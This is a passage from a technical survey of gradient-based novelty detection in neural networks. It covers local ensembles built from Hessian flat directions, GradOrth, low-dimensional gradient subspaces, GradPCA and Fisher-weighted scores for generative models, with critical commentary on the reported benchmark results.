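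For the parabola, the gradient with respect to (a, b, c) is (1, x, x²), and the only flat direction is (0, −1, 1)/√2. The score is therefore |x² − x|/√2. It is zero at the two training points, 0.18 at x = 0.5 and 4.24 at x = 3. Miani and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linearised networks, using the directions in which the Gauss-Newton matrix has zero eigenvalues. The variance is zero at every training input, and it is positive at a new input unless the rows of its Jacobian are linear combinations of the rows of the training inputs' Jacobians.

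Unlike the Laplace variance, this score does not depend on the prior precision. In the three-weight model, the input (30, 10, 0) scores zero and (1, 0, 2) scores 2. But the score does not measure the uncertainty caused by noisy labels. A parabola fitted to three noisy points has a score of zero everywhere, even though new measurements would produce a different curve. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that underspecification is only one component of a prediction's uncertainty.

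The method also makes some assumptions like those in a prior. It takes steps of the same average size in every flat direction, and what counts as the same size depends on how the model is written. For example, measuring a feature in centimetres instead of metres rescales its weight, which can change the ranking of inputs even though the model can still represent the same functions. Similarly, *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) points out that rescaling the weights of ReLU layers changes the Hessian.

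### Finding the steep directions

Computing the residual requires only the m steep directions. Madras and colleagues find them with the Lanczos iteration, which Lanczos introduced in *An Iteration Method for the Solution of the Eigenvalue Problem* (1950) to find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix. The iteration needs only the Hessian's product with a given vector, which a program can compute by differentiating twice, without storing the full matrix.

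Repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian amplifies its components along the steep directions. In the three-weight model, starting from (1, 0, 1), one multiplication gives (10, 6, 0) and a second gives (136, 120, 0), which already points nearly along the steepest direction, (1, 1, 0).

Repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian would find only the direction of greatest curvature. The Lanczos iteration finds more directions by keeping the intermediate results and making each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. After k steps, the k perpendicular vectors form the columns of a matrix V. The iteration also gives a small k-by-k matrix T = V^T (Hessian) V, whose eigenvectors are easy to compute because its only non-zero entries are on the diagonal and the two neighbouring diagonals. Multiplying these eigenvectors by V gives approximate eigenvectors of the Hessian, and those with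 the largest eigenvalues are usually very accurate.

In exact arithmetic, each new vector would need correcting against only the previous two, so the program would need to hold just three vectors at a time. In practice, rounding errors build up and the vectors stop being perpendicular. Madras and colleagues therefore correct each new vector twice against all the earlier ones. This keeps the vectors perpendicular, but the program must store all m of them. Sketched Lanczos, a later method by Miani and colleagues, compresses the stored vectors. Computing the Hessian on small batches of data also adds noise to the eigenvectors.

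Choosing m is harder than computing the vectors. If m is too small, some steep directions remain among the flat ones, and the score includes weight changes that would damage the fit, so familiar inputs can score high. If m is too large, the method removes directions that the data do not constrain, and the score leaves out some of the disagreement. With m = 3 in the three-weight model, every input would score zero. Madras and colleagues give no rule for choosing m, but trying many values takes little computation because the first m vectors from a longer run can be reused.

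A small regression shows both effects. The training data followed a noisy sine curve, with inputs between −1 and 0 and between 1 and 2, and the test inputs ranged from −3 to 4. With a network of about 20 weights, removing two directions already gave an AUROC above 0.9, and removing ten worked best. Beyond ten, the iteration began to remove directions that should have stayed in the local ensemble. The results were good even though some of the estimated eigenvectors were far from the true ones.

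### Comparison with retrained networks

If the derivation describes real networks, the score should be high where independently trained networks disagree. Madras and colleagues tested this on four tabular datasets by training 20 networks on each, with the same architecture and data but different random seeds. For every test input, they compared the standard deviation of the 20 predictions with the average of the 20 networks' scores. The correlation was 0.87 for wine quality, 0.76 for Boston house prices, 0.76 for the ages of abalone and 0.50 for the progression of diabetes. They attribute the lower correlation for diabetes to noisier data.

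These correlations support the derivation, but they probably overstate how well the method works in practice. A straight-line fit would explain only between 25% and 76% of the variance in disagreement (the squares of the correlations). Averaging the score over 20 networks also removes noise that would remain in normal use, since a local ensemble is meant to avoid training more than one network.

In experiments by Sharma and colleagues, five trained networks detected novel inputs better than a local ensemble on the rotated digits and the aircraft images, but worse on wine. A method that only approximated the disagreement between trained networks would be unlikely to outperform those networks, although five networks give only a rough estimate of that disagreement.

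### Inputs that break a pattern in the training data

In the next experiment, Madras and colleagues deliberately created a gap in the training data. They added new features to the same four datasets, and each new feature was a weighted average of two existing ones. During training, a network could use the new feature or the two old ones interchangeably, so the data did not determine how the network should divide weight between them. For the novel inputs, they drew the new feature's value independently of the other two, so each value was still plausible by itself and only the relation between the features had changed.

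They compared the score with three distances from a test input to its nearest neighbour in a familiar validation set, measured using the raw features, the activations of the whole network or the activations of its last hidden layer. Local ensembles had a higher AUROC than all three on the wine data, for any number of added features from one to five, and the results on the other datasets were similar. Adding noise to the new features, which makes the relation less exact, had little effect on the results. This is the paper's clearest success, in a setting that matches the theory closely. The networks were also small, with roughly 2,500 weights, and the Lanczos iteration ran for up to 2,000 steps, so it could remove most of the steep directions.

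The harder version used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes. Madras and colleagues trained networks to predict whether a person was male, or whether annotators had called the person attractive. They kept only training images in which this label matched an irrelevant attribute, either wearing glasses or a hat. For example, in one training set all the men wore glasses and none of the women did. The novel inputs were images in which the label and the irrelevant attribute did not match. The networks had 1.37 million weights, and the method removed 3,000 directions.

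The table gives the AUROC for each combination of label and irrelevant attribute.

| Method | Male, glasses | Male, hat | Attractive, glasses | Attractive, hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local ensemble, loss gradient | 0.770 | 0.684 | 0.454 | 0.456 |
| Local ensemble, prediction gradient | 0.364 | 0.544 | 0.519 | 0.582 |
| Low confidence | 0.738 | 0.677 | 0.461 | 0.433 |
| Nearest neighbour, pixels | 0.561 | 0.550 | 0.521 | 0.547 |
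| Nearest neighbour, all activations | 0.584 | 0.578 | 0.503 | 0.533 |
| Nearest neighbour, last hidden layer | 0.589 | 0.517 | 0.480 | 0.497 |

The loss-gradient version did best on the two tasks with the label "male" and worse than chance on the other two. The prediction gradient, to which the proof applies most directly, scored 0.364 on the first task, so it usually ranked the novel images as more familiar. Madras and colleagues' claim that their method is the best or close to the best on each task holds only if one picks the better version for each task, which a user could not do without labelled novel images.

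The eigenvalues may explain why a local ensemble clearly beat the baselines on only two of the four tasks (male with glasses, attractive with hat). On those two, the largest negative eigenvalue was smaller relative to the largest positive one, and removing more directions improved the results. The networks for the other two tasks may not have been close enough to a minimum for the theory to apply.

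The error rates suggest another explanation. The networks misclassified at most 6% of the familiar images but between 90% and 98% of the novel ones. The label and the irrelevant attribute disagree in every novel image, so the networks must have learned to recognise glasses or hats. A network that ignored them could also have fitted the training images, so the data did leave these predictions undetermined. But if training nearly always produces a network that recognises glasses or hats, retrained networks would agree on the same wrong answers. A network that ignores them may also be too far away in weight space to reach in small steps.

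### The minimum over candidate labels

Because the input's label is missing, Madras and colleagues compute the loss-gradient score for each possible label and take the smallest value. An input therefore scores high only if its loss gradient has a large component in the flat directions for every possible label.

For a classifier with two classes and one logit, it is easy to see what this does. If p is the predicted probability of class 1, the loss gradient is (p − 1) g(x) for label 1 and p g(x) for label 0, where g(x) is the gradient of the logit. The smaller of the two scores is

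(1 − confidence) × ‖residual of g(x)‖,

where confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. Variation in confidence can easily outweigh variation in the residual.

Madras and colleagues noticed that the loss-gradient version and plain confidence do well and badly on the same tasks, and suggest this multiplication as the reason. On the four CelebA tasks, the AUROC of the loss-gradient version minus that of confidence ranges from −0.007 to 0.032. The experiments by Sharma and colleagues fit this explanation. For classifiers, they also sampled possible labels and took the minimum, and local ensembles came within 0.003 of output entropy on their three classification tasks. These results are therefore weak evidence about flat directions.

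Taking the minimum over candidate values causes a different problem in regression with squared error. The loss gradient is zero when the candidate equals the prediction, so the score shrinks towards zero for every input as the number of candidates grows. Using the gradient of the prediction instead of the loss avoids this.

Madras and colleagues also used the loss-gradient version for active learning, in which a model chooses the examples that people should label next. They started with 20 labelled images of handwritten digits or clothing, two from each class. In each round they scored 500 unlabelled images, added the ten with the highest scores to the training set and retrained the network. On both datasets, error rates fell faster than with randomly chosen images, and the advantage grew in later rounds. Removing more than ten directions brought no further improvement. Random choice was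 the only baseline. Since this version of the score depends so much on confidence, choosing the images with the least confident predictions might have worked as well.

### Flat directions as the signal

A matrix is ill-conditioned if its largest eigenvalue is many times its smallest. Methods that invert the Hessian divide by its eigenvalues, so directions with eigenvalues near zero dominate the result. If the true eigenvalue is 10⁻⁸ and the estimate is 10⁻⁶, the corresponding term is 100 times too small. The usual remedy is to add a constant to every eigenvalue.

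Madras and colleagues argue that this treats useful information as a numerical fault. Near-zero eigenvalues mark the flat directions, which the training data leave unconstrained, and these are what a detector of undetermined predictions should look for. Their score keeps only the terms for flat directions and gives each a weight of 1 instead of dividing by its eigenvalue. Influence estimates can need the opposite treatment. *TLXML* (2025), which estimates how training tasks affect a model, discards the flat directions because the model's position along them depends on its starting weights and the training algorithm.

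The argument is strongest against a Laplace approximation without a prior, because a positive prior precision α already prevents division by near-zero eigenvalues. As α approaches zero, the two methods rank inputs by nearly the same quantity. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the ranking needs a prior to justify it.

*Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* raises the more direct objection that flat directions may contain no real diversity. The paper describes a classifier with 2,181 weights, trained on 1,000 points arranged in a spiral. Moving the weights by half the length of the weight vector within the 500 flattest directions left every point's predicted label unchanged. A step about 100 times smaller within the three steepest directions visibly moved the boundary between the classes. The paper concludes that models reached along flat directions are equivalent as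 functions, so an ensemble of them would show little disagreement.

This result narrows the claim for local ensembles but doesn't refute it. A label can stay the same while the logit changes, and the test covered only points in the same plane as the training data, not inputs of a new kind. Madras and colleagues also define flatness more loosely. Their method would remove ten directions from this classifier and keep the other 2,171, including many with moderate curvature, while the experiment used only the 500 flattest. The useful disagreement between models in a local ensemble may come from the moderately curved directions. If so, the models would not fit the training data quite equally well, and the choice of m would matter more than the theory suggests.

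### Other minima and later methods

Madras and colleagues concede that a local ensemble cannot fully replace an ensemble of trained networks. Networks trained from different random starting points can reach separate minima and may give different predictions for the same input, even if every model near one of those minima gives the same prediction. A low score therefore means only that small changes to this particular network would not alter the prediction, and even this relies on a linear approximation.

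Later work still aims to estimate disagreement from one network. *TULiP* (2025) also linearises the network and perturbs its weights, but it bases the size of the disagreement on an analysis of how training changes a network. *Bayes without Underfitting* treats the flat directions as a posterior. It avoids storing eigenvectors by working through the training data in batches, since a weight change that preserves all the training predictions must preserve those in every batch. The algorithm starts with a random weight change, removes the part that would alter the predictions on the first batch, does the same for each of the other batches, and repeats the cycle. The result converges to a random change in the directions that no batch constrains. Miani, Roy and Hauberg applied this algorithm to image models with 28 million weights.

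Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues (2021), in *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics*, applied the original method to a network that recognises phases of matter. Its inputs were quantum states of particles on a chain of 12 sites, each described by 924 numbers. The network decided whether the particles were spread evenly or alternated between full and empty sites. It had only 720 weights, so Dawid and colleagues could compute the entire Hessian. They removed 12 directions, the smallest number at which the scores of all the test inputs began to settle. (Their paper warns that a low m omits unconstrained directions, but it is a high m that does so.)

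They created novel inputs by shuffling the 924 numbers in some of the test states. They compared the local ensemble score with the loss computed as if the network's prediction were correct, which is higher when the network is less confident. Near the transition between the phases, this loss did not reveal the shuffled states, and one of them received a more confident prediction than its unshuffled neighbours. The local ensemble score was clearly higher for every shuffled state than for its neighbours. This is better evidence than the CelebA results that the residual can add information beyond confidence, although shuffling produces a crude kind of novelty. The score also rose for ordinary states near the transition, so comparing each state with its neighbours is an easier test than separating all novel states from all familiar states with a single threshold.

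## Distance from the gradient directions of known classes

A local ensemble removes the steep directions from a gradient because the training data have already fixed the weights along them. Another group of methods, all designed for classifiers, uses a similar subspace but treats the gradient as a learned representation of the input, like the features in a hidden layer, rather than as a measure of the effect of changing the weights. If the gradients of familiar inputs occupy only a few directions, an input whose gradient points elsewhere is probably novel.

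Principal component analysis (PCA) can then be used to detect novel inputs. It finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. These directions, called principal components, are the top eigenvectors of the vectors' covariance matrix. In 2007, Hoffmann applied a version of PCA to novelty detection, using the squared distance from the principal subspace as the score. This works only if familiar inputs lie close to the subspace and novel ones do not, so the choice of vectors is crucial. The argument for using gradients is that a trained classifier's gradients tend to group by class.

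### The neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018, is the inner product of two inputs' prediction gradients:

Θ(x, x′) = g(x)^T g(x′).

The neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′) measures how much training on x′ affects the prediction for x. One step of gradient descent on x′, with learning rate η, changes the output at x by about −η Θ(x, x′) times the derivative of the loss with respect to the output at x′.

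For N training inputs, the kernel is a matrix with N rows and N columns. In the three-weight model, the gradients (3, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0) give a matrix with 10 on the diagonal and 6 off it. Its eigenvalues are 16 and 4, the same as the nonzero eigenvalues of G. In general, if the columns of a matrix A are the training gradients, then A^T A is the kernel and A A^T is the much larger matrix that PCA would analyse (apart from centring). The two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues, and multiplying an eigenvector of the kernel by A gives the matching direction in weight space. A program can therefore find the principal components from whichever matrix is smaller.

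The kernel stays fixed during training in infinitely wide networks, but in ordinary networks it gradually takes on the structure of the task, a process known as alignment. *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) plots the kernels of three networks trained on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, using 12 images from each of ten classes. With the images sorted by class, bright squares appear along the diagonal because gradients have large inner products within a class and small ones between classes. Training on a picture of a cat therefore mostly affects the predictions for other pictures of cats.

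If the alignment were perfect, every training gradient would equal the mean gradient of its class. With C classes, all the gradients would lie in the span of C vectors, and the kernel would have rank at most C. For CIFAR-10, the gradients of all 50,000 training images would span at most ten dimensions. Real gradients deviate from their class means, and the methods below differ in how much deviation they allow for.

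### GradOrth

Behpour, Doan and colleagues (2023) present *GradOrth* as the first method to use a subspace of a network's gradients for this task, although local ensembles and SCOD had already done so. GradOrth's subspace actually comes from the features that enter the last layer, not from gradients. The program collects these features by passing training images through the network, ten per class for ImageNet and five per class for CIFAR. It then finds the features' main directions with a singular value decomposition, which works like PCA without centring, and keeps enough directions to retain 97% of the features' total squared length.

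The justification is that the loss gradient of the last layer is the outer product of an error vector and the feature vector, so each of its rows is a multiple of the feature vector. Seleznova and colleagues object that nothing shows why the main directions of the features should be meaningful directions for the gradients. They are partly right, because the error vector gives some inputs more weight than others, so the main directions of the gradients can differ from those of the features. But the rows of every training gradient still lie in the span of the training features.

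For a new input, GradOrth projects the last layer's loss gradient onto the subspace and uses the length of the projection as its score. A short projection marks the input as novel. (The abstract associates novelty with a large "orthogonal projection" because the paper uses that term for the residual, the part of the gradient outside the subspace.) The score does not include the residual's length, so an input can look novel because its gradient points away from the subspace or because its gradient is short.

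The length of the gradient depends heavily on the stand-in label, which the GradOrth paper's method section doesn't specify. No official code was available, and Seleznova and colleagues used a label spread evenly over all classes in their reimplementation, for consistency with the original paper. With ten classes and this label, a fully confident prediction gives an error vector of length 0.95. A prediction that assigns equal probability to every class gives a length of zero, so the input gets the most novel score possible regardless of its features.

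In 2023, Behpour and colleagues reported that GradOrth's FPR95 was 2.71 to 8.05 percentage points lower than that of strong existing methods. Those figures are now mainly of historical interest. In the reimplementation, GradOrth's average AUROC ranged from 0.661 to 0.929 across six benchmarks, so its success depends heavily on the network and the data.

### Low-dimensional gradients

Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection*, do take the subspace from gradients, and they use all the network's weights. To avoid needing a label, they differentiate the energy, which is minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. The result is an average of the logits' gradients, weighted by the predicted probabilities:

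energy gradient = − Σ_y p(y | x) (gradient of logit y).

For a confident prediction, this is close to the negative gradient of the largest logit, so it does not shrink to zero the way the loss gradient does when the predicted class is the label.

Some weights have much larger gradients than others. To keep these from dominating, Wu and colleagues subtract the training mean from each entry of the gradient and divide by that entry's standard deviation. This amounts to a diagonal Fisher normalisation. If the energy defines a probability density over inputs, the covariance of its gradients estimates that density's Fisher matrix, and they keep only the diagonal. (The Fisher matrix F of a classifier concerns the distribution of labels instead.) They left out the rescaling for two of their four CIFAR-10 networks because the variance matrix had too many infinite values.

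They offer two ways to build the subspace. One is PCA by power iteration, which starts with K random directions, multiplies them by the matrix of training gradients and then by its transpose, makes the results perpendicular again, and repeats. Automatic differentiation computes both products without storing the gradients. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, finding 200 components took 14 hours on four GPUs. The other uses the mean gradient of each class, which took about 20 seconds.

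Wu and colleagues measured how much of the gradient each subspace leaves out by dividing the length of the residual by the length of the whole gradient and averaging over 1,000 images. They also measured FPR95 for a nearest-neighbour detector in each subspace, averaged over four sets of novel images.

| Subspace | Directions | Relative residual, training images | Relative residual, test images | FPR95 |
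|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class means | 10 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 39.1% |
| PCA | 10 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 36.1% |
| PCA | 200 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 21.6% |

A relative residual of 0.66 means that 43% of the gradient's squared length lies outside the subspace. The class means capture almost as much of it as the best ten directions, but ten directions are too few. With 200, less than 1% of the squared length of a familiar image's gradient remains outside. For pictures of house numbers, the relative residual was 0.87, so about three quarters of the squared length was outside.

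The detector does not use the residual, even though the residual clearly separates these two groups. It passes only an input's coordinates inside the subspace to an existing detector that normally takes features. One such detector measures the distance to the k-th nearest training example. Others need class scores, so Wu and colleagues first train a small linear classifier on the coordinates. They rule out the residual because of the computation it would take in such a large space. But the Pythagorean theorem gives its length from the lengths of the gradient and the projection, both of which are easy to compute by this stage.

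On ImageNet with ResNet-50, Wu and colleagues' best gradient-based detector had an average FPR95 of 23.0%, against 30.7% for the best detector that used features. This advantage comes entirely from one of the four sets of novel images, photographs from the Places collection. Without Places, the average is 30.7% for gradients and 29.8% for features. Four gradient-based detectors had an FPR95 of 0% on Places, but the same detectors accepted between 35% and 68% of the Places images when applied to other networks. Wu and colleagues interpret the 0% result as a sign of a large difference between Places and ImageNet in gradient space, and illustrate it with one pair of images. An undetected difference in how the two sets of files were prepared could also explain it.

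The results on the other three ImageNet networks are better evidence. On each, the best gradient-based detector's FPR95 was 5 to 7 points lower than the best feature-based detector's. On CIFAR-10, gradients reduced FPR95 by 11 points for one network and by less than one point for the other three.

The method is slow because every new input requires a backward pass through the whole network. Wu and colleagues measured 687 milliseconds per image for ResNet-18, nearly all of it taken up by that pass.

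### GradPCA

GradPCA, a method by Seleznova and colleagues, relies directly on alignment. If the gradients of each class cluster around their mean, GradPCA can apply PCA to the C class means instead of the individual gradients.

The program first computes the mean gradient of each class, then subtracts the mean of these means from each one. With C classes, the inner products of the centred means form a small C × C matrix. The program finds this matrix's eigenvectors, converts them into directions in weight space and keeps enough of them to retain 99% of the variation among the class means. Because the centred means sum to zero, there are at most C − 1 directions. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it kept 568 directions for one network and 432 for another.

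For a new input, it subtracts the same overall mean from the gradient and computes

score(x) = ‖projection‖ / ‖gradient‖.

This score is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the subspace, so the gradient's length does not affect it. A low score marks the input as novel. The relative residual of Wu and colleagues contains the same information, since the squares of the score and the residual add to 1. A residual of 0.66 corresponds to a cosine of 0.75, and a residual of 0.08 to a cosine of 0.997.

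A classifier has C logits, but this procedure needs a single output to differentiate. The paper's description of the algorithm uses the largest logit by default, while its experimental section says that the program averages the logits. The appendix supports averaging, since it says that the program sums the gradients over all outputs, which gives the same cosine as averaging them. The appendix also says that the default uses only the weights of the final classifier layer. The reported memory use of 7.5 GB for ImageNet is consistent with this, since 1,000 vectors of that layer's size would occupy about that much.

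In the classifier layer, the derivative of the summed logits with respect to any class's weights is the feature vector, so the gradient is C identical copies of that vector, one per class. The copies don't affect the cosine, so according to the appendix, default GradPCA is equivalent to PCA on the class means of the features. If the method used the largest logit instead, only the predicted class's weights would have a nonzero gradient. Inputs assigned to different classes would then have perpendicular gradients whatever the network had learned, apart from any shared bias terms.

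### A condition that proves an input novel

Seleznova and colleagues also prove that a detector of this type can sometimes establish with certainty that an input is novel. They first show that for any fixed detector, there is some distribution of novel inputs on which it does no better than chance. They therefore define an input as novel if it lies outside the support of the training distribution, roughly the set of inputs that have some chance of occurring.

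Let h(x) be any representation of the input, such as a gradient, and let S be the average of h(x) h(x)^T over the training distribution. By the theorem, x is novel if h is continuous at x and h(x) has a nonzero component v orthogonal to the range of S. To see why, note that v^T S v = 0. This is the average of (v^T h)^2 over familiar inputs, so their representations have no component along v, except with probability zero. If x were familiar, inputs near x would occur with positive probability, and by continuity their representations would also have a component along v, which is a contradiction.

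An input inside the range may still be novel. If S has full rank, every input is inside the range, so the theorem can't identify any novel ones.

In practice S is unknown, and a second theorem allows for error in estimating it. Suppose S has rank exactly C, its smallest nonzero eigenvalue is λ, and the estimate differs from S by at most ε in spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Let s be the share of h(x)'s squared length that lies in the top C directions of the estimate. Then x is certain to be novel if

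s < 1 − 2ε / (λ − ε).

With λ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.78, so an input with 70% of its squared length inside the subspace is certain to be novel. If ε reaches a third of λ, the threshold falls to zero and the theorem can no longer be used to prove that an input is novel.

This guarantee is hard to apply to GradPCA. The theorem assumes that the true matrix has rank C and allows for a noisy estimate. In GradPCA, the estimate has low rank by construction, but the true matrix also contains the variation within classes and may have full rank. If it does, the theorem's assumption fails, however accurate the class means are. The paper's experiments do not use the bound to set a threshold, and they report only AUROC and FPR95.

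### Testing the rank of familiar gradients

Measurements by Wu and colleagues count against the idea that familiar gradients occupy only about C directions. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the best ten directions left out 38% of the squared length of a test image's gradient. If the rank were ten, they would leave out nothing. The average cosine between a test image's gradient and the mean gradient of its class was 0.47 on CIFAR-10 and 0.45 on ImageNet. Both values are much higher than the near-zero cosine of random vectors in such a large space, but far from 1, which would mean perfect alignment.

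The kernel can show bright blocks even when most of each gradient is specific to its own example. Suppose each gradient is the sum of a part common to its class, of length 1, and an individual part of length 1.9, perpendicular to all the other parts. Two gradients from the same class then have an inner product of 1, and two from different classes have an inner product of zero if the common parts are also perpendicular. A plot of the kernel would show clear blocks with a brighter diagonal. But each gradient's cosine with its class's common part would be only 0.47, the kernel would have full rank, and the individual part would account for more than three quarters of each gradient's squared length.

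This result may not apply to GradPCA, because the two papers use different gradients. Wu and colleagues differentiate with respect to all the weights and then rescale every entry, which increases the influence of weights whose gradients hardly vary and could spread the variation over more directions. By default, GradPCA uses only the classifier layer's gradients and doesn't rescale them. In well-trained classifiers, the features entering that layer often concentrate around their class means (neural collapse), so a rank near C is more plausible there.

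Some results in the GradPCA paper also suggest that class means omit useful directions. One variant applies PCA to the gradients of 5,000 individual images and can keep more than C directions. On a CIFAR-10 network pretrained on a larger dataset, it reduced FPR95 from 20.2% to 3.0%. On a network trained only on CIFAR-10, it made little difference: FPR95 rose from 36.8% to 38.1%, and AUROC rose from 0.929 to 0.936.

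### Benchmark results

Seleznova and colleagues tested GradPCA on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet. For each dataset, they used two publicly available networks with similar accuracy. One was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection, and then fine-tuned on the dataset, while the other was trained only on the dataset. The novel images included house numbers, textures and photographs of scenes.

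The table gives AUROC averaged over the sets of novel images. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that ordinary PCA on features does not separate novel inputs well. Their method, kernel PCA, scales each feature vector to unit length and transforms it nonlinearly before applying PCA.

| Dataset | Pretrained | GradPCA | GradOrth | Kernel PCA on features | Nearest neighbours on features | Confidence |
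|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 0.960 | 0.797 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.862 |
| CIFAR-10 | no | 0.929 | 0.920 | 0.937 | 0.941 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-100 | yes | 0.940 | 0.929 | 0.954 | 0.922 | 0.821 |
| CIFAR-100 | no | 0.860 | 0.855 | 0.877 | 0.839 | 0.821 |
| ImageNet | yes | 0.821 | 0.661 | 0.788 | 0.730 | 0.617 |
| ImageNet | no | 0.902 | 0.903 | 0.787 | 0.613 | 0.715 |

GradPCA beats confidence on all six benchmarks but comes first on only one, pretrained ImageNet. The paper claims that GradPCA performs consistently, and the evidence for this is good. Its mean score across the benchmarks is 0.902, compared with 0.883 for kernel PCA, and it has no very bad result, whereas nearest neighbours ranges from 0.990 down to 0.613. However, the claim that GradPCA ranks in the top three "in virtually every setting" is too strong, because it comes fourth and sixth among all the tested methods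 on the two CIFAR-10 networks.

On pretrained CIFAR-100, GradPCA scores 0.940, second to kernel PCA, which uses no gradients and scores 0.954. This comparison is uncertain because the paper's tables for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 list nearly identical kernel PCA results, including the averages, so one of the rows is probably a copying error. Kernel PCA is also sensitive to one setting, and Seleznova and colleagues chose the value that gave the best results on ImageNet, while GradPCA used its default settings throughout.

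Results were similar on a Vision Transformer, an image classifier with a different architecture. GradPCA had the highest AUROC, 0.914, but the next-best method reached 0.906. In a harder test on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 images as the novel inputs, GradPCA came second to nearest neighbours on the pretrained network (0.937 against 0.960).

### Pretrained and task-specific features

Seleznova and colleagues explain the changes in ranking by dividing detectors into two groups. Some look for regularities in familiar data, as GradPCA and nearest neighbours do. Others look for abnormal behaviour by the network, such as low confidence. Pretraining on varied images should give general features with a clear geometry, which helps detectors in the first group. It may also suppress the irregular behaviour that the second group depends on. (One sentence in the paper gives the resulting advice the wrong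 way round.)

The CIFAR results mostly fit this explanation. Nearest neighbours and GradPCA both do better on the pretrained networks. On both networks without pretraining, the best detector was GAIA, which looks for abnormal patterns in the derivatives of the output with respect to the input and the hidden features. The ImageNet results fit less well, because GradPCA's AUROC was lower on the pretrained network (0.821 against 0.902), although it ranked higher there. Each dataset also has only one network of each kind, and the two differ in more than pretraining. For example, the pretrained CIFAR network has 50 layers and the other has 34.

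### Layers, labels and random seeds

Since the default version appears to use only features, the experiments on earlier layers are a better test of whether gradient directions are useful. Applying GradPCA to one group of intermediate layers raised AUROC from 0.940 to 0.972 on the pretrained CIFAR-100 network, which was higher than kernel PCA. Using intermediate layers also raised AUROC from 0.929 to 0.964 on the CIFAR-10 network without pretraining. These gains agree with earlier findings that alignment is often strongest in intermediate layers. But the early layers of that CIFAR-10 network gave AUROCs of 0.44 and 0.54, close to chance, and the best layers varied between networks. Seleznova and colleagues recommend choosing the layers by experiment, which is difficult without examples of the expected novel inputs.

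If the method depends on alignment with the classes, it should fail when the labels are meaningless. Seleznova and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with some of the labels randomly replaced. AUROC fell from 0.865 with correct labels to 0.708 with 30% noise and 0.496 with 80%. The decline fits the theory, but accuracy fell too, from 88% to 12%, and other detectors may also fail on a network that has learned so little.

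The random seed also affects the results. Ten networks with nearly identical accuracy had AUROC values between 0.862 and 0.898, which the paper describes as mild variation, and FPR95 values between 54% and 64%. The amount of data used to compute the class means matters much less, since a tenth of the ImageNet training set gave an AUROC within 0.001 of the full set's.

### Later detectors

*GROOD* (El Araby, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025) also compares gradients, but takes them with respect to an artificial prototype, a point in feature space that represents novel data, rather than the network's weights. An input's score is the distance from its gradient to the nearest training gradient. This requires a familiar input to have similar training examples, but does not require familiar gradients to lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

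The cosine score cannot flag a novel input whose representation lies mostly inside the familiar subspace. Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues address this weakness in *Detecting Out of Distribution Samples using Class Centered Residual Energy* (2026). Their detector measures how much of an input remains in the directions that PCA discards, after centring by class. It also measures alignment with the classifier's weights, so it can still recognise novel inputs with a large component in the main directions. They report consistent improvements over strong baselines on convolutional networks and transformers.

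## Fisher-weighted gradient size in generative models

The methods in the previous sections mostly start from a network that predicts labels. A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs, and many generative models assign each input a probability density, called its likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found, in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, that novel inputs can have higher likelihoods than familiar ones, so a low likelihood is not a reliable sign of novelty. They tested normalising flows, which turn an image into Gaussian noise through invertible steps; variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image and reconstruct it; and PixelCNNs, which predict each pixel from earlier ones. After training on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, all three gave higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. One response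 is to measure the size of the likelihood's gradient with respect to the weights, scaled by the Fisher matrix, instead of using the likelihood itself.

### Why the likelihood fails

*Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) quotes averages from the 2018 paper of 3.46 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and 2.39 for house numbers, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. An image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. Treating high likelihood as the sign of novelty doesn't work either, because the training data have surprisingly little effect on how a model ranks datasets. For example, models trained on house numbers also give house numbers high likelihoods. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) reports that likelihood-based detection fails particularly often when the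 novel data are simpler than the training data.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that familiar inputs lie in the model's typical set, which need not include the points of highest density. In a 100-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, the density is highest at the origin, but nearly all samples lie about 10 units away, because the far greater volume at that distance outweighs a density e^50 times lower. The paper's typicality test therefore flags an input if its log-likelihood is far above or below the average for familiar data.

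The likelihood also depends on the input's encoding. When Dauncey and colleagues converted 20 CIFAR-10 images from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness, the change in bits per dimension ranged from 0.18 to 1.76. That range is wider than the gap between CIFAR-10 and house numbers. The conversion adds a term to the log-likelihood that depends on the image but not on the weights, so the gradient with respect to the weights is the same in either encoding.

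### Rao's statistic

The score of an input is the gradient of its log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters:

s(x) = gradient of log p(x | w) with respect to w.

No label or stand-in is necessary, because the input itself is the observation. The Fisher matrix F is here the average of s(x) s(x)^T over inputs drawn from the model. In 1948 the statistician C. R. Rao introduced the statistic

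R(x) = s(x)^T F^-1 s(x)

to test whether fitted parameters suit new data. Its average under the model equals the number of parameters, p. To see this, write R(x) as Tr(F^-1 s s^T). Averaging replaces s s^T with F, which leaves the trace of the p × p identity matrix.

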